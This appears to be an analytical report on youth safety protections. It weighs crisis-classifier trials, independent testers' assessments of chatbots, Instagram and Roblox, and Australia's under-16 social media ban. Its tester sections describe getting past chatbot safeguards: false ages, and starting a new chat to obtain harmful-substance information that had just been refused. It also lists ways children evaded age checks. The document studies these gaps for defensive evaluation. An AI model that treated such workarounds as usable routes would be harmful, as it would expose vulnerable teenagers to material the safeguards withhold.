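The evidence on conversation-level classifiers comes from people whom a model has already flagged. Koko ran the best-known trial in 2017, when it was an app where people posted about stressful situations and other users helped them see things differently. It now hosts the safety plan that Claude's crisis banner may offer. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, reports the results. Morris co-founded Koko.

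Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the app. Its classifiers then scanned their posts for signs of a crisis, including suicidal thoughts, abuse and eating disorders. If the classifiers' confidence was low, three human moderators reviewed the post, usually within a couple of minutes. The system flagged 1,580 people.

All participants saw a list of crisis services. People in the control group then went on using Koko as usual, while those in the treatment group had to say how likely they were to use the services. About 22% answered "very likely". The rest could pick a worry from a menu of common ones and read a short response to it. Someone afraid that a helpline would send the police, for example, learned that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

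Koko asked everyone a few hours later whether they had tried any of the services. Among the 41% who replied, reported use was 23% higher in the treatment group. The typical reply came about 11 hours after the person saw the list.

The missing replies make the result quite uncertain. The two groups replied at almost the same rate, which is reassuring, but people who did not reply were slightly more likely to have been at high risk. If the extra exchange made no difference to those people, the absolute gain among everyone flagged would be about two fifths of the measured gain.

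More importantly, the trial doesn't show whether a crisis banner works. Both groups had been flagged and both saw the list of helplines, so the 23% is the benefit of talking through someone's reasons for not seeking help. A banner that only lists helplines is closer to what the control group received. Chatbots could copy the more successful version fairly easily, since asking why someone doesn't want to call is an ordinary reply.

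The trial also reports measured error rates for a live crisis classifier, which is unusual. On more than 10,000 labelled posts, the classifier had a sensitivity of 64% and a false alarm rate of about 2%. The people it missed got neither the list nor the exchange.

About 18% of the flagged users told Koko that it had misclassified them, and another 17% said they had been writing about someone else. Yet among those who replied to the follow-up, 41% of the first group and 48% of the second said they had used a crisis service. Some may have denied being in crisis because they feared the consequences of admitting it. A company that counted every such denial as a false alarm could underestimate its classifier's accuracy.

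### A second trial, with a different result

*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) tested Koko's idea on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. The researchers recruited people aged 16 or over whose answers to a self-test indicated severe suicidal thoughts and who did not expect to contact the helpline. Participants picked a reason for their reluctance, most often that their problems were not serious enough. The treatment group then read a message tailored to that reason, with quotations from counsellors and someone who had sought help, while the control group read general advice.

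| | Koko | Dutch helpline |
|---|---|---|
| How the service found people | Classifier and moderators | Self-test |
| People in the trial | 1,580 | 1,222 |
| Control group received | List of crisis services | General advice |
| Treatment group received | List plus responses to their worries | Message tailored to their reason |
| Share with follow-up data | 41% | 63% |
| Outcome | Reported use of a crisis service within hours | Clicking the helpline link straight away |
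| Result | 23% higher with treatment | 33.1% with treatment, 35.7% without |

The difference in clicks was not statistically significant. Based on the confidence interval, the tailored message might have raised the share who clicked from 35.7% to about 40% at most. An increase as large as Koko's would have raised it to 44%.

The trials are not a perfect match, since the Dutch one excluded people who already expected to call and could not follow anonymous visitors who called later. Its treatment group rated themselves more likely to contact the helpline in future, but a stated intention is weaker evidence than a click. Together, the trials make a modest benefit from tailored messages plausible but far from established.

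Fewer than 10% of people who take the ordinary Dutch self-test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In the trial, about a third of those who finished clicked through, in the control group as well as the group that read the tailored text. Even if nobody who dropped out clicked, the shares would be 20% and 24%. Both groups had to give a reason for their reluctance and finished with a choice between "exit" and "helpline". Those features may have mattered more than the tailored text, although the volunteers could also have been more open to help than the average visitor. A chatbot company could test whether such features matter by randomising the layout of its banner.

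Newer work has mostly extended the approach without settling whether it works. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues built a similar automated exchange for people whose suicidal thoughts researchers were tracking, and ran a usability study (*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, 2024).

### Contacting a helpline and avoiding self-harm

Neither trial measured self-harm. Contact with a helpline is a reasonable early sign of benefit, but it may not lead to further care. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of 24 studies, includes one in which 44% of suicidal or distressed callers who received a referral went on to use mental health care. Cost, insurance and their own attitudes stopped many of the others. A call may still help even if it leads to no further care.

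Suppose 1,000 users are in crisis and a classifier with Koko's sensitivity flags 640 of them. If 35% of those flagged would contact a helpline anyway, raising that number by 23% adds about 52 people. If one in 20 of these extra contacts prevents an episode of self-harm, the system prevents two or three episodes. That could easily justify a short automated exchange, which costs almost nothing, but it would protect only a small fraction of the users the classifier flags.

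A service could avoid some of these losses by providing more of the help itself. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* cites a randomised trial with 2,452 adolescents in which a single online session of 20 to 30 minutes outperformed a comparison programme. The session taught behavioural activation, which treats low mood by getting people to do more rewarding things. A distressed teenager can start it without phoning a stranger, though it isn't a substitute for emergency help.

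### A trial that would compare the two designs

None of these trials compares a user-level gate with a conversation-level classifier. Their results also can't be ranked against each other, because a small change in average mood among ordinary users is a different kind of benefit from a rise in helpline use among people in crisis.

A direct comparison could randomly assign teenagers to one of four versions of the same chatbot:

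| | No conversation classifier | Conversation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard account | Neither protection | Classifier only |
| Teen-default account | Gate only | Both protections |

The researchers would confirm every participant's age with a parent, so that the trial measured the teen account's effect on teenagers who have it. They could then account for the missed-minor rate separately. The classifier would run as it does in the real product, because its misses are part of its effect.

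The analysis should include everyone assigned to each version, not just the people flagged. Koko could compare flagged users because both groups had used the same app until they were flagged. A teen account might change what people are willing to write, so the teenagers flagged on it could differ from those flagged on a standard account.

The trials have to measure outcomes outside the service. A gate that drives distressed teenagers to another chatbot would reduce the number of crises in the company's logs even if the teenagers were worse off, and a new classifier would increase the number just by detecting more of them. Better measures would include questionnaires about anxiety and depression, hospital records of self-harm, and, with permission, time spent on other apps. Allcott and colleagues tracked app use for about a quarter of their participants and found a shift to other apps that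 earlier trials relying on self-reports had not made clear.

Serious outcomes are rare, so the trial would have to be large. Suppose 2% of participants would otherwise go to hospital for self-harm within a year, and one of the protections cuts that to 1.6%. Detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 35,000 teenagers. The same 35,000 could test both protections if neither changed the effect of the other, since half would have the teen account and half, chosen separately, would have the classifier. Finding out whether the protections interact would take several times as many people, as would randomising whole schools, which might be necessary if friends shared accounts.

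The group with neither protection is an ethical problem, because no company should ignore a suicidal teenager for the sake of a control group. One solution is to keep the chatbot's normal crisis replies and a basic helpline message in all four versions. The classifier would trigger extra help, such as a Koko-style exchange or contact from a trained person. An independent board could stop the trial early if one group did clearly worse.

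Adults need a separate trial because, of the two designs, only the classifier is meant to protect them. Researchers could also give some consenting adults the teen version for a few months to measure what adults lose when an age gate wrongly restricts them. Companies currently have to guess this when they decide how cautious the gate should be.

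## What outside testers found in live products

Trials can show whether a protection helps the people who receive it, while outside testers check whether it appears when it should. As with a test purchase at a gambling site, they open accounts as a teenager, a parent or a person in crisis, behave as that person might, and record what the product does. According to Common Sense Media's *Risk Assessments* page, the organization's testers simulate young people's use of AI products in both single messages and longer exchanges.

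Such tests can prove that a promised protection sometimes fails, but not how often it fails for real users, because the testers choose the accounts and the messages, often to probe weak points. Test accounts also lack the months of history and daily routine that age prediction partly relies on. But testers can try things that a short benchmark leaves out. After an earlier assessment of teen mental health support, Common Sense Media urged chatbot companies to fix safeguards that weaken in long conversations, a problem that Kalinich and colleagues later measured.

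### Instagram's protections for accounts it knows are teenagers'

Meta introduced Instagram Teen Accounts in September 2024. They are private by default, limit who can message the teenager and use the strictest filter for sensitive content. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, published in September 2025 by the child-safety group Fairplay and several partners, tested whether these protections and Instagram's older ones worked. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety executive, ran the first round of tests in March 2025. The research group Cybersecurity for Democracy joined him for a second round in June and July.

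The testers checked 47 of the 53 safety announcements on Meta's list. They set up test accounts to represent teenagers, supervising parents and hostile strangers. They left the teen accounts on default settings and tested them when new and again after two weeks.

| Rating | Meaning | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Discontinued, or easy to get round in under three minutes | 30 (64%) |
| Yellow | Works, but with a serious limitation, such as reducing harm without preventing it | 9 (19%) |
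| Green | Works as described | 8 (17%) |

The scale is strict. A filter that a determined teenager could evade in two minutes gets a red rating even if it protects many others who never try to. Each announcement also counts equally, so a discontinued reminder lowers the total as much as a broken limit on messages from strangers. The 64% is a share of Meta's announcements and is a poor measure of how much risk remains.

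Some of the failures were serious. In March, adult test accounts could start conversations with teenagers who didn't follow them, four years after Meta announced it was blocking this. Meta had fixed the problem by the second round of testing, but Instagram still recommended adult strangers for teenagers to follow, and those adults could then message the teenagers who followed them.

All eight features for sensitive content got red ratings. With the strictest filter on, Instagram recommended sexual, violent and self-harm material to the teen accounts, and simple variations on blocked searches still led to harmful content. Once, Meta's AI assistant correctly identified a search as being about eating disorders, while the results on the same screen recommended accounts with eating-disorder content. Meta evidently had a model that could detect the risk, but the search results didn't reflect that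 model's output.

Reuters' *Teens still at risk on Instagram despite safety features* (2025) confirmed some of the findings. Its reporters got past a blocked search with their own teen test account. They also saw internal documents in which Meta's safety staff warned that the company had failed to maintain its automated detection of eating-disorder and self-harm content. As a result, Meta couldn't reliably avoid promoting such content to teenagers. These documents are probably better evidence than any test account, because the staff who wrote them could see the whole system and explained why the filters failed.

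In these tests, the testers gave teenage ages and got teen accounts, so the user-level gate worked. The protection they then got depended largely on whether Instagram could recognise harmful content. A user-level gate can decide which filter applies to a teenager, but that filter is still a classifier that misses some harmful content.

The features that worked tended to need less judgement. Reuters lists among them a mode that silences notifications at night and a rule that parents must approve changes to a child's settings. Both can run on the account's status and a clock. The limit on messages from strangers depends only on ages and on who follows whom, and it worked once Meta repaired it. Content filters need constant upkeep because people keep finding new ways to refer to the same things. One exception to the pattern is a tool meant to block all of a harasser's accounts, which failed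 even though it doesn't have to understand any content.

Meta called the findings misleading. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that teenagers with these protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. That could be true even if most of the ratings are fair, since an unreliable filter still removes some harmful posts. Fairplay acknowledges that its tests can't measure how often teenagers come to harm, and asks Meta to survey users and publish the results. Meta's 2026 settlement provides for outside audits of its age checks, but auditing only those checks would not have caught these failures.

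### Signs of age that didn't change the account

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, examined what happens when a teenager gets an adult account as part of its assessment of ChatGPT for Teens. Testers registered several ChatGPT accounts with an age of 19. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as middle-school homework and summer camps, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the age, but no account moved to the teen version.

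*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, includes OpenAI's defence. The company says its system deliberately looks for several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. In the meantime, users get some extra content protections, though weaker ones than in the teen version.

A seven-day test therefore can't show that the accounts would never have switched. But it does show that a 13-year-old who states their age can spend a week in the adult version, and OpenAI says this could last two weeks. OpenAI's policy is to default to the safer version when it is unsure, and a user who has spent days discussing middle school and says they are 13 should surely create some doubt. There is a case for waiting, since a single statement might be a joke or part of a story and acting on it would restrict more adults, but waiting is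 hard to reconcile with that policy.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) of Claude found a similar gap in a service that should have no users under 18. Between January and late February, testers opened accounts with false ages and wrote as teenagers. Claude often asked how old they were before discussing sensitive subjects. If they avoided the question, it assumed they were teenagers and adjusted its replies. But it didn't remove them or refuse to continue, even when it had substantial evidence of their age. Anthropic has since broadened its grounds for disabling accounts, so a teenager's account might now be disabled sooner.

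The assessment rated Claude a moderate risk even though minors can get past its age limit, and Claude's replies in a crisis were among its main strengths. xAI's chatbot Grok has a Kids Mode, but Common Sense Media found unacceptable risks for teenagers in every mode it tested, including that one. A model's behavior can matter more than whether the service has a version for children.

Common Sense Media argues that the most responsible response to an apparent teenager on Claude would be to refuse to engage or end the chat. That would enforce the age rule, but in a crisis it would also cut off the support that Common Sense Media praises in its assessment. It might be better to deal with the crisis first and the account afterwards.

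Claude's protection was weakest when testers started a new conversation. Some testers who had shown signs of suicidal thinking could open a new chat and get detailed information about harmful substances that Claude had just refused to give. Signs of a tester's age also didn't carry over to the new chat. Claude's memory feature had gaps on safety topics even when it was on, and users could edit or delete what it stored about them, including their age.

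A record attached to the user would carry over to a new chat, as OpenAI's safety summaries for ChatGPT do. But letting users delete stored information also protects their privacy. An adult who had one terrible night may not want a chatbot to treat them as fragile for the next month, and a company that removed the delete button to protect teenagers would remove it for that adult too.

### Crisis help that appears in the wrong places

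In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers medical questions. In February, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published an evaluation of it in *Nature Medicine*. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (2026) describes the evaluation as the first independent safety review of the product.

*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes a test of ChatGPT Health on 60 cases that clinicians wrote across 21 areas of medicine. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or gender, whether anyone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had insurance. This produced 960 responses. Three physicians independently judged how urgently each patient needed care.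 ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and overestimated it in 65% of non-urgent cases.

The product should show a banner for 988, the American suicide and crisis line, when someone describes thoughts of self-harm. The banner sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases and failed to appear in higher-risk ones. Patients with suicidal thoughts were less likely to get crisis help if they had identified a method of self-harm. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, called this failure the most alarming in the study, according to Fox News' *ChatGPT could miss your serious medical emergency, new study suggests*.

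To fix this kind of error, a company has to train the model to rank messages better, because changing the threshold isn't enough. If the model ranks a specific plan below a vague thought, any threshold low enough to catch the plan will also flag many vague thoughts.

The study is weaker evidence of how common the error is. Its 60 cases covered 21 areas, or about three per area, so the suicide result may rest on a handful of scenarios. The researchers also tested the product at only one point in time, soon after launch. *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study* reports OpenAI's response that ChatGPT Health should refer people who express suicidal intent to 988, just as ChatGPT does, but this intended behaviour was never in dispute.

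The assessment of ChatGPT for Teens has a larger set of crisis prompts. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis or medical resource. Testers ran the prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds, once before the August launch and once after. The table covers the replies to those 201 prompts.

| Replies that | Before launch | After launch |
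|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could easily be chance. The drop in hotlines is less likely to be chance, but the Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen version may not have caused it. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%, while the share giving any resource stayed at 88%. The hotline share also fell for psychosis, from 64% to 32%, but rose for substance use, from 4% to 58%.

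ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in 27 of its 30 replies to prompts about ADHD, though the clinicians judged that none of the prompts called for one. That is a false alarm rate of 90% on this one topic, while ChatGPT missed 26% of the prompts that did warrant a resource. As with ChatGPT Health, the main problem seems to be which conversations get help, more than how much help the product gives overall.

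The replies were better than these figures suggest. Clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT generally refused to provide methods of self-harm, plans for restrictive eating or sexual role-play. But after the launch, only 13% of its replies to the 201 crisis prompts included a question. Before the launch, virtually all did, and the question was often a check on whether the teenager was safe at that moment. VERA-MH scores five things, including whether a chatbot asks directly about risk, so a chatbot could do well on refusing dangerous requests and still lose marks for not asking.

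OpenAI disputes the overall picture. It told Fried that its own larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period. Like Meta's count of removed underage accounts, that total could rise even if detection didn't improve. OpenAI hasn't given the more relevant figure, which is the share of at-risk teenagers who saw a hotline resource.

### Why parents received no alerts

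The most publicised finding about ChatGPT for Teens was that more than a dozen new accounts sent no parental alerts. Testers played four characters in crisis, in conversations of under five minutes to an hour, and made the danger explicit early. OpenAI objects that many of the accounts were not ready to send alerts. It told the institute that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and has since added this to its help page.

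The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its interpretation, but it didn't publish how many accounts were in each group. If only five had been linked long enough, the lack of alerts would be compatible with a true alert rate of up to 45%. With twelve, the limit would be 22%. Either rate would disappoint a parent who expected to be alerted to an explicit crisis.

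Testers did receive four alerts on two older accounts that they had used for weeks. On the first account, before the launch, the alerts came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. On the second, after the launch, both alerts came within an hour of testing on those topics. A parent needs only one alert per crisis, so the ratio of four alerts to the hundreds of crisis prompts on these accounts is a poor measure of sensitivity.

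The institute infers from this contrast that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on the severity of any one of them. But the older accounts had also been linked for far more than three hours, so either their long histories or the time since linking could have produced the alerts. A better test would introduce a crisis on accounts that had been linked for a month and used only for homework. If those accounts produced alerts, the new ones probably failed because of the linking delay.

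Even the more mundane explanation leaves a gap in protection, because parents may well link accounts on the evening they become worried, and the alerts won't work for the first few hours. The Family Online Safety Institute also found delays, among other weaknesses, when it tested OpenAI's earlier parental controls with a simulated teenager in November 2025, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026).

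OpenAI and the testers also disagree about what some features are for. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in a tutoring mode, but the teenager can leave that mode at will. The institute counts this as a failure, whereas OpenAI told Fried that it designed the feature to be flexible. Quiet Hours, which shut the app completely, worked better, although testers found a way around them too.

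Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports. This gives the institute a possible conflict of interest, but one that would encourage lenient ratings. Common Sense Media still gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "unacceptable risk", for everyone under 18.

Before the tests began, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked their accounts, how long alerts took to arrive and how often the system failed to send one. Testers with a dozen accounts can only roughly estimate the delay and the failure rate, and they cannot tell how many families have linked accounts. OpenAI could get the number of linked families and the delay from its own records, and could estimate the failure rate by having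 people review a random sample of teenagers' conversations.

### Real chats that got past Roblox's filter

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, has both age settings and a chat filter. Some games run separate servers for players aged 9 and over and for those aged 13 and over. The filter replaces prohibited text with hash marks before other players see it. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines what the filter let through. The study used real conversations instead of simulated ones, so it avoids the main weakness of test accounts.

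The researchers recorded the chat window on public servers of four popular games in 2024 and 2025, and used software to convert the video into text, collecting about two million messages from 105,214 users. They divided the messages into blocks of 50 and labelled 2,000 blocks by hand to compare several language models and choose the best one to screen the rest. People then reviewed a sample of 440 blocks that the model had marked as unsafe with high confidence. Of these, 322 contained unsafe messages that were still visible to players, including grooming, sexual content, threats and talk of self-harm.

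The study doesn't provide a miss rate for Roblox's filter. Calculating one would require knowing how many unsafe messages the filter correctly masked. It masked at least part of 88,273 messages, or 4.3% of the total, but nobody checked how many of those were unsafe. The researchers' own screening model, which is separate from Roblox's filter, missed 29% of the unsafe blocks in the hand-labelled sample, so they treat their findings as a lower bound on the unsafe chat that players saw.

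The filter could catch isolated explicit words, but it often missed harm that developed over several messages. A question about someone's town or their account on another app may be harmless on its own but alarming after a question about their age. The researchers also followed 94 users whose messages Roblox had repeatedly masked with hash marks. Many reworded the message or spread its meaning over several lines. The hash marks helped them by showing immediately which wording had failed.

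Moderating chat between strangers is harder in one respect than detecting a crisis on a chatbot, because a person trying to groom a child has a reason to deceive the classifier, while someone confiding in a chatbot often doesn't. A minimum age doesn't help much, because it keeps younger children off a server without keeping adults out.

A small number of users accounted for most of the masked messages. Kaushik and colleagues therefore recommend that Roblox track repeat offenders across games and reserve slower, more capable models, and perhaps human moderators, for them. This would be a user-level measure built from conversation-level flags, but it would restrict the people who cause the danger instead of those who need protection. It could protect children without first establishing that they are children. It is less useful to a chatbot company because a private conversation with a chatbot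 involves no other person to restrict.

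## What happened after age limits became law

Test accounts can show how an age gate fails, but not how many children it keeps out nationwide. Australia has the best evidence on that because in December 2025 it became the first country to bar under-16s from holding social media accounts.

Australia's law covers ten platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram and Facebook. Most previously had a minimum age of 13. Companies must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts, and initially faced fines of up to A$49.5 million if they didn't. Children and parents face no penalty. Companies can choose their own methods, though the regulator, eSafety, told them beforehand that relying on the age a user gives would not be enough. The law only restricts accounts, so a 12-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in.

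### Fewer accounts, but almost as much use

eSafety surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, and one parent of each, just before the law took effect. In March and April 2026, about three months after it did, eSafety surveyed 1,021 of these pairs again. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports on the 803 children who were still under 16. The table shows the share who had their own account, and the share who had used each platform in the past four weeks with or without one.

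| Platform | Own account, before | Own account, after | Any use, before | Any use, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 33.2% | 23.3% | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| Snapchat | 28.6% | 23.3% | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| TikTok | 28.2% | 21.7% | 35.8% | 34.6% |
| Instagram | 21.6% | 19.3% | 26.4% | 25.5% |
| Facebook | 12.4% | 11.2% | 17.3% | 17.2% |
| Any of the ten | 52.4% | 42.1% | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The last figure mostly reflects YouTube, which many children watch without an account, as the law allows. The fall in account ownership is a fairer measure of the policy, and it is still modest. About seven in ten of the children who had an account before the law still had one afterwards. A quarter no longer had any, but most of them kept using the platforms without one. Only about 6% of the original account holders had stopped using all ten platforms.

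Every Australian under 16 came under the law on the same day, so eSafety had no untreated group to compare them with. The true effect could be larger than the survey result, because the children were a few months older at the follow-up. Older children are more likely to use social media, so account ownership might otherwise have risen. The effect could also be smaller, if some children hid accounts they knew they weren't supposed to have. The 218 teenagers in the follow-up who were 16 or 17 by then could have provided a rough comparison, but eSafety left them out of the report.

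*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) uses older teenagers as a comparison group. The researchers surveyed 436 people aged 12 to 16 before the law and 408 of them again three months after it. Their main method, a regression discontinuity design, compares teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16. The two groups should be alike in most ways, except that the law covers only the younger one.

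The study found no clear difference in daily social media use, but it was too small for that result to mean much. Only 87 teenagers were close enough to 16 for the main comparison, and the 95% confidence interval extended more than 80 percentage points in each direction. The researchers had planned the sample size to detect a difference as large as 90% versus 45%.

Their simpler figures are more suggestive. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. The two changes differ by 17 or 18 points, which hints that a before-and-after survey like eSafety's may understate the effect. But the older group had only 100 members, some of whom may have just become old enough to open accounts legally, and the researchers had planned to rely on a different comparison.

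### How children kept their accounts

eSafety asked the 357 children who still had an account why they had been able to keep it. They could give several reasons, and those with accounts on several platforms answered for each.

| Reason | Share of children with an account |
|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| Their account listed an age of 16 or above | 37.1% |
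| The platform's age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them get round the restriction | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN | 7.4% |
| A parent reported the account, but the platform left it open | 4.1% |
| They appealed and got the account back | 2.5% |

A VPN (virtual private network) routes a person's internet traffic through another place and can make them appear to be in a country without the restriction. Few Australian children seem to have needed one. In the survey by Barnes and colleagues, only 2% to 3% of under-16s reported using a VPN or similar service, while 15% to 19% reported using a fake account.

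Some children may have given false ages before the law took effect. A ten-year-old who claimed to be 13 to get past the old age limit would, at 13, have an account that listed their age as 16, and could keep it without doing anything new. This may help explain why *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), based on focus groups with Australians aged 12 to 16, describes children who frequently got round the ban, whereas eSafety found little sign of elaborate evasion.

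The age checks also had avoidable faults. eSafety's compliance report, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), found that some companies let children repeat the same check until they passed, which the laboratory tests had shown to be risky. Some platforms also encouraged children to attempt a check even after they had given an age under 16. When a company already lists a child as under 16, the only change a check can make is to misclassify the child as older.

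Lueks and colleagues point out that no kind of age assurance stops an adult from setting up a device or account as their own and then letting a child use it.

### Five million accounts and far fewer children

In January 2026, the Australian government announced that companies had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts within days of the law taking effect. In *4.7 million accounts deactivated, removed or restricted*, Albanese and Wells presented this total as evidence that the law was working. By early March, companies had blocked over 300,000 more accounts, bringing the total to about 5 million.

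That figure counts accounts rather than children, so it can be consistent with a ten-point fall in account ownership. Australia has roughly two million children aged 10 to 15. In eSafety's survey, about a third of those who used their own account before the law said they had lost one because of it, which implies about 360,000 children nationally. Even if each had lost five accounts, the total would be only 1.8 million.

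Many of the others were probably dormant or duplicate accounts. Some may have belonged to children outside the survey's age range, or to adults whom a company mistook for children. The later 300,000 also includes new accounts that children tried to open after the law began. A child who lost an account and opened another would add to the total while remaining on the platform.

Closing dormant accounts was still worthwhile because, as eSafety notes, a child with several accounts could otherwise have switched to one the company had left open. But the total is a poor measure of how many children the law kept out, and eSafety warns against using the early figures to judge whether a company complied.

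Parents' reports can mislead too. In a separate eSafety survey of 898 parents of 8- to 15-year-olds in January and February, the share who said their child had an account fell from 49.7% before the law to 31.3% after it. That is a drop of 18 points, compared with 10 in the children's own reports. The surveys covered different ages and months, but part of the gap may come from accounts that parents didn't know about.

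### What parents stopped seeing

Among children who had recently used social media, the share whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23.3% to 33.3% overall, and from 35.4% to 49.1% among those aged 10 to 12. The share also rose for girls, but the changes for boys and for 13- to 15-year-olds were not statistically significant.

Children may have become more secretive, or parents may have assumed that the law had dealt with the problem. eSafety suggests that publicity before the ban may instead have made parents unusually attentive when they were first surveyed. Whatever the cause, parents who don't know that their child is using a platform are less likely to notice trouble there. Parents of 10- to 12-year-olds also reported fewer arguments about social media, although the children reported no such change. The parents may have reported fewer arguments partly because they knew less about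 their children's use.

### Where children spent more time

The surveys found some signs of displacement. The share of children who used messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and the share who played online games every day rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. Use of Pinterest, which the law did not cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and use of BeReal, a photo-sharing app, from 0.2% to 2.2%. Use of Reddit also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%, as did use of the livestreaming site Kick, from 0.2% to 1.1%, although both were among the ten restricted platforms.

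The law may not have caused all of these changes. Girls used messaging more often, but they used social media as often as before. Boys used social media less often, with no significant rise in messaging. If children were replacing social media with messaging, both changes should have occurred in the same group. The first survey also took place around the end of the Australian school year and the second during term, so some habits may have changed because of the school calendar.

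Some families did prepare for the ban. One parent told eSafety that their daughter had exchanged phone numbers with friends and set up a WhatsApp group before it began. Such preparation could explain why messaging rose among children who never lost their accounts. Moving to a group chat is also fairly benign, since school friends can stay in touch without an endless feed of recommended videos, though private messages are harder for anyone else to monitor.

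Children do not seem to have moved to chatbots. eSafety found no significant change in how often they used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. In the survey by Barnes and colleagues, 23% to 40% of teenagers, depending on age, said they were spending less time with AI companions since the law, while 8% to 12% said they were spending more. But most children could still get onto social media during the period these results cover, and a ban that worked might push more of them elsewhere.

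### Little change in wellbeing

Before the law, 43.8% of children expected it to affect them negatively and 19.3% positively. Three months later, 65.4% reported no effect, 19.9% a negative one and 11.5% a positive one. The most common complaints were difficulty communicating and feeling less connected. Children who felt better off mentioned less screen time, better relationships and less pressure to be online.

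eSafety found no significant change in children's sleep quality, self-esteem, psychological distress or general wellbeing. This isn't good evidence that losing social media has no effect on them, because so few children lost it. About 13% of all the children in the survey went from having an account to having none. Suppose each of them gained as much as the young women in the trial of leaving Instagram, about 0.11 standard deviations. The average for all 803 children would rise by only about 0.014, far too little for a survey of this size to detect.

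Beliefs about other people changed more than behaviour did. The share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought that those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Fewer parents felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed (17.3%, down from 22.6%). Trials of individuals can't measure this kind of collective effect. News coverage of the ban may have produced much of the change, which could fade if children keep seeing their friends online. One child complained to eSafety about following the rules and missing out on Instagram while friends still had the app.

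### Six months later, and still no court case

eSafety planned a larger survey for June and July 2026, but does not appear to have published the results by early December. Less rigorous evidence suggests that not much changed in the meantime. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) describes a survey by Pureprofile, a commercial research company, in which 78% of under-16s were still using social media platforms six months after the ban. Figures published in August put the fall in teenagers' TikTok use at just one percentage point, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Social media ban*.

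Enforcement has been slow. In March, eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on action in at least some of the cases by mid-year. In June, the government introduced a bill to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). By 20 October, eSafety was using new powers to prepare a Federal Court case over all five services, but had not filed it. The law also faces challenges in the High Court, Australia's highest, which held hearings in November (ABC News, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*).

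The companies maintain that they are following the law. Stanciuc reports that by August, Meta had blocked more than 750,000 Australian Facebook and Instagram accounts whose owners it believed were under 16. Meta also argued that phone operating systems or app stores should give every app a single reliable signal of age. That would address the inconsistency between platforms, but it would also move much of the responsibility from Meta to Apple and Google.

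### Age checks on pornography sites

Age-verification laws for pornography sites are a second case. A site that complies blocks every visitor who hasn't shown that they are an adult, whereas an Australian child with a social media account usually keeps it until the company suspects that they are too young.

The measured changes are much larger. Barnes and colleagues contrast their results with Britain, where visits to pornography sites fell by 30% to 50% after age checks became mandatory in July 2025. They also report that VPN subscriptions surged, in some cases by more than 1,000%.

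A VPN is much more useful for avoiding age checks on adult websites than on social media. A site that checks ages only for visitors from certain countries will usually let in someone who appears to be elsewhere. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult websites in Europe with two commercial VPN services, and only one site appeared to detect and block the VPNs. Social media companies can look beyond a visitor's apparent location, because an account may have years of Australian friends and posts. Similarly, Lueks and colleagues note that moving a Google or Apple app store account to another country is much harder than switching on a VPN.

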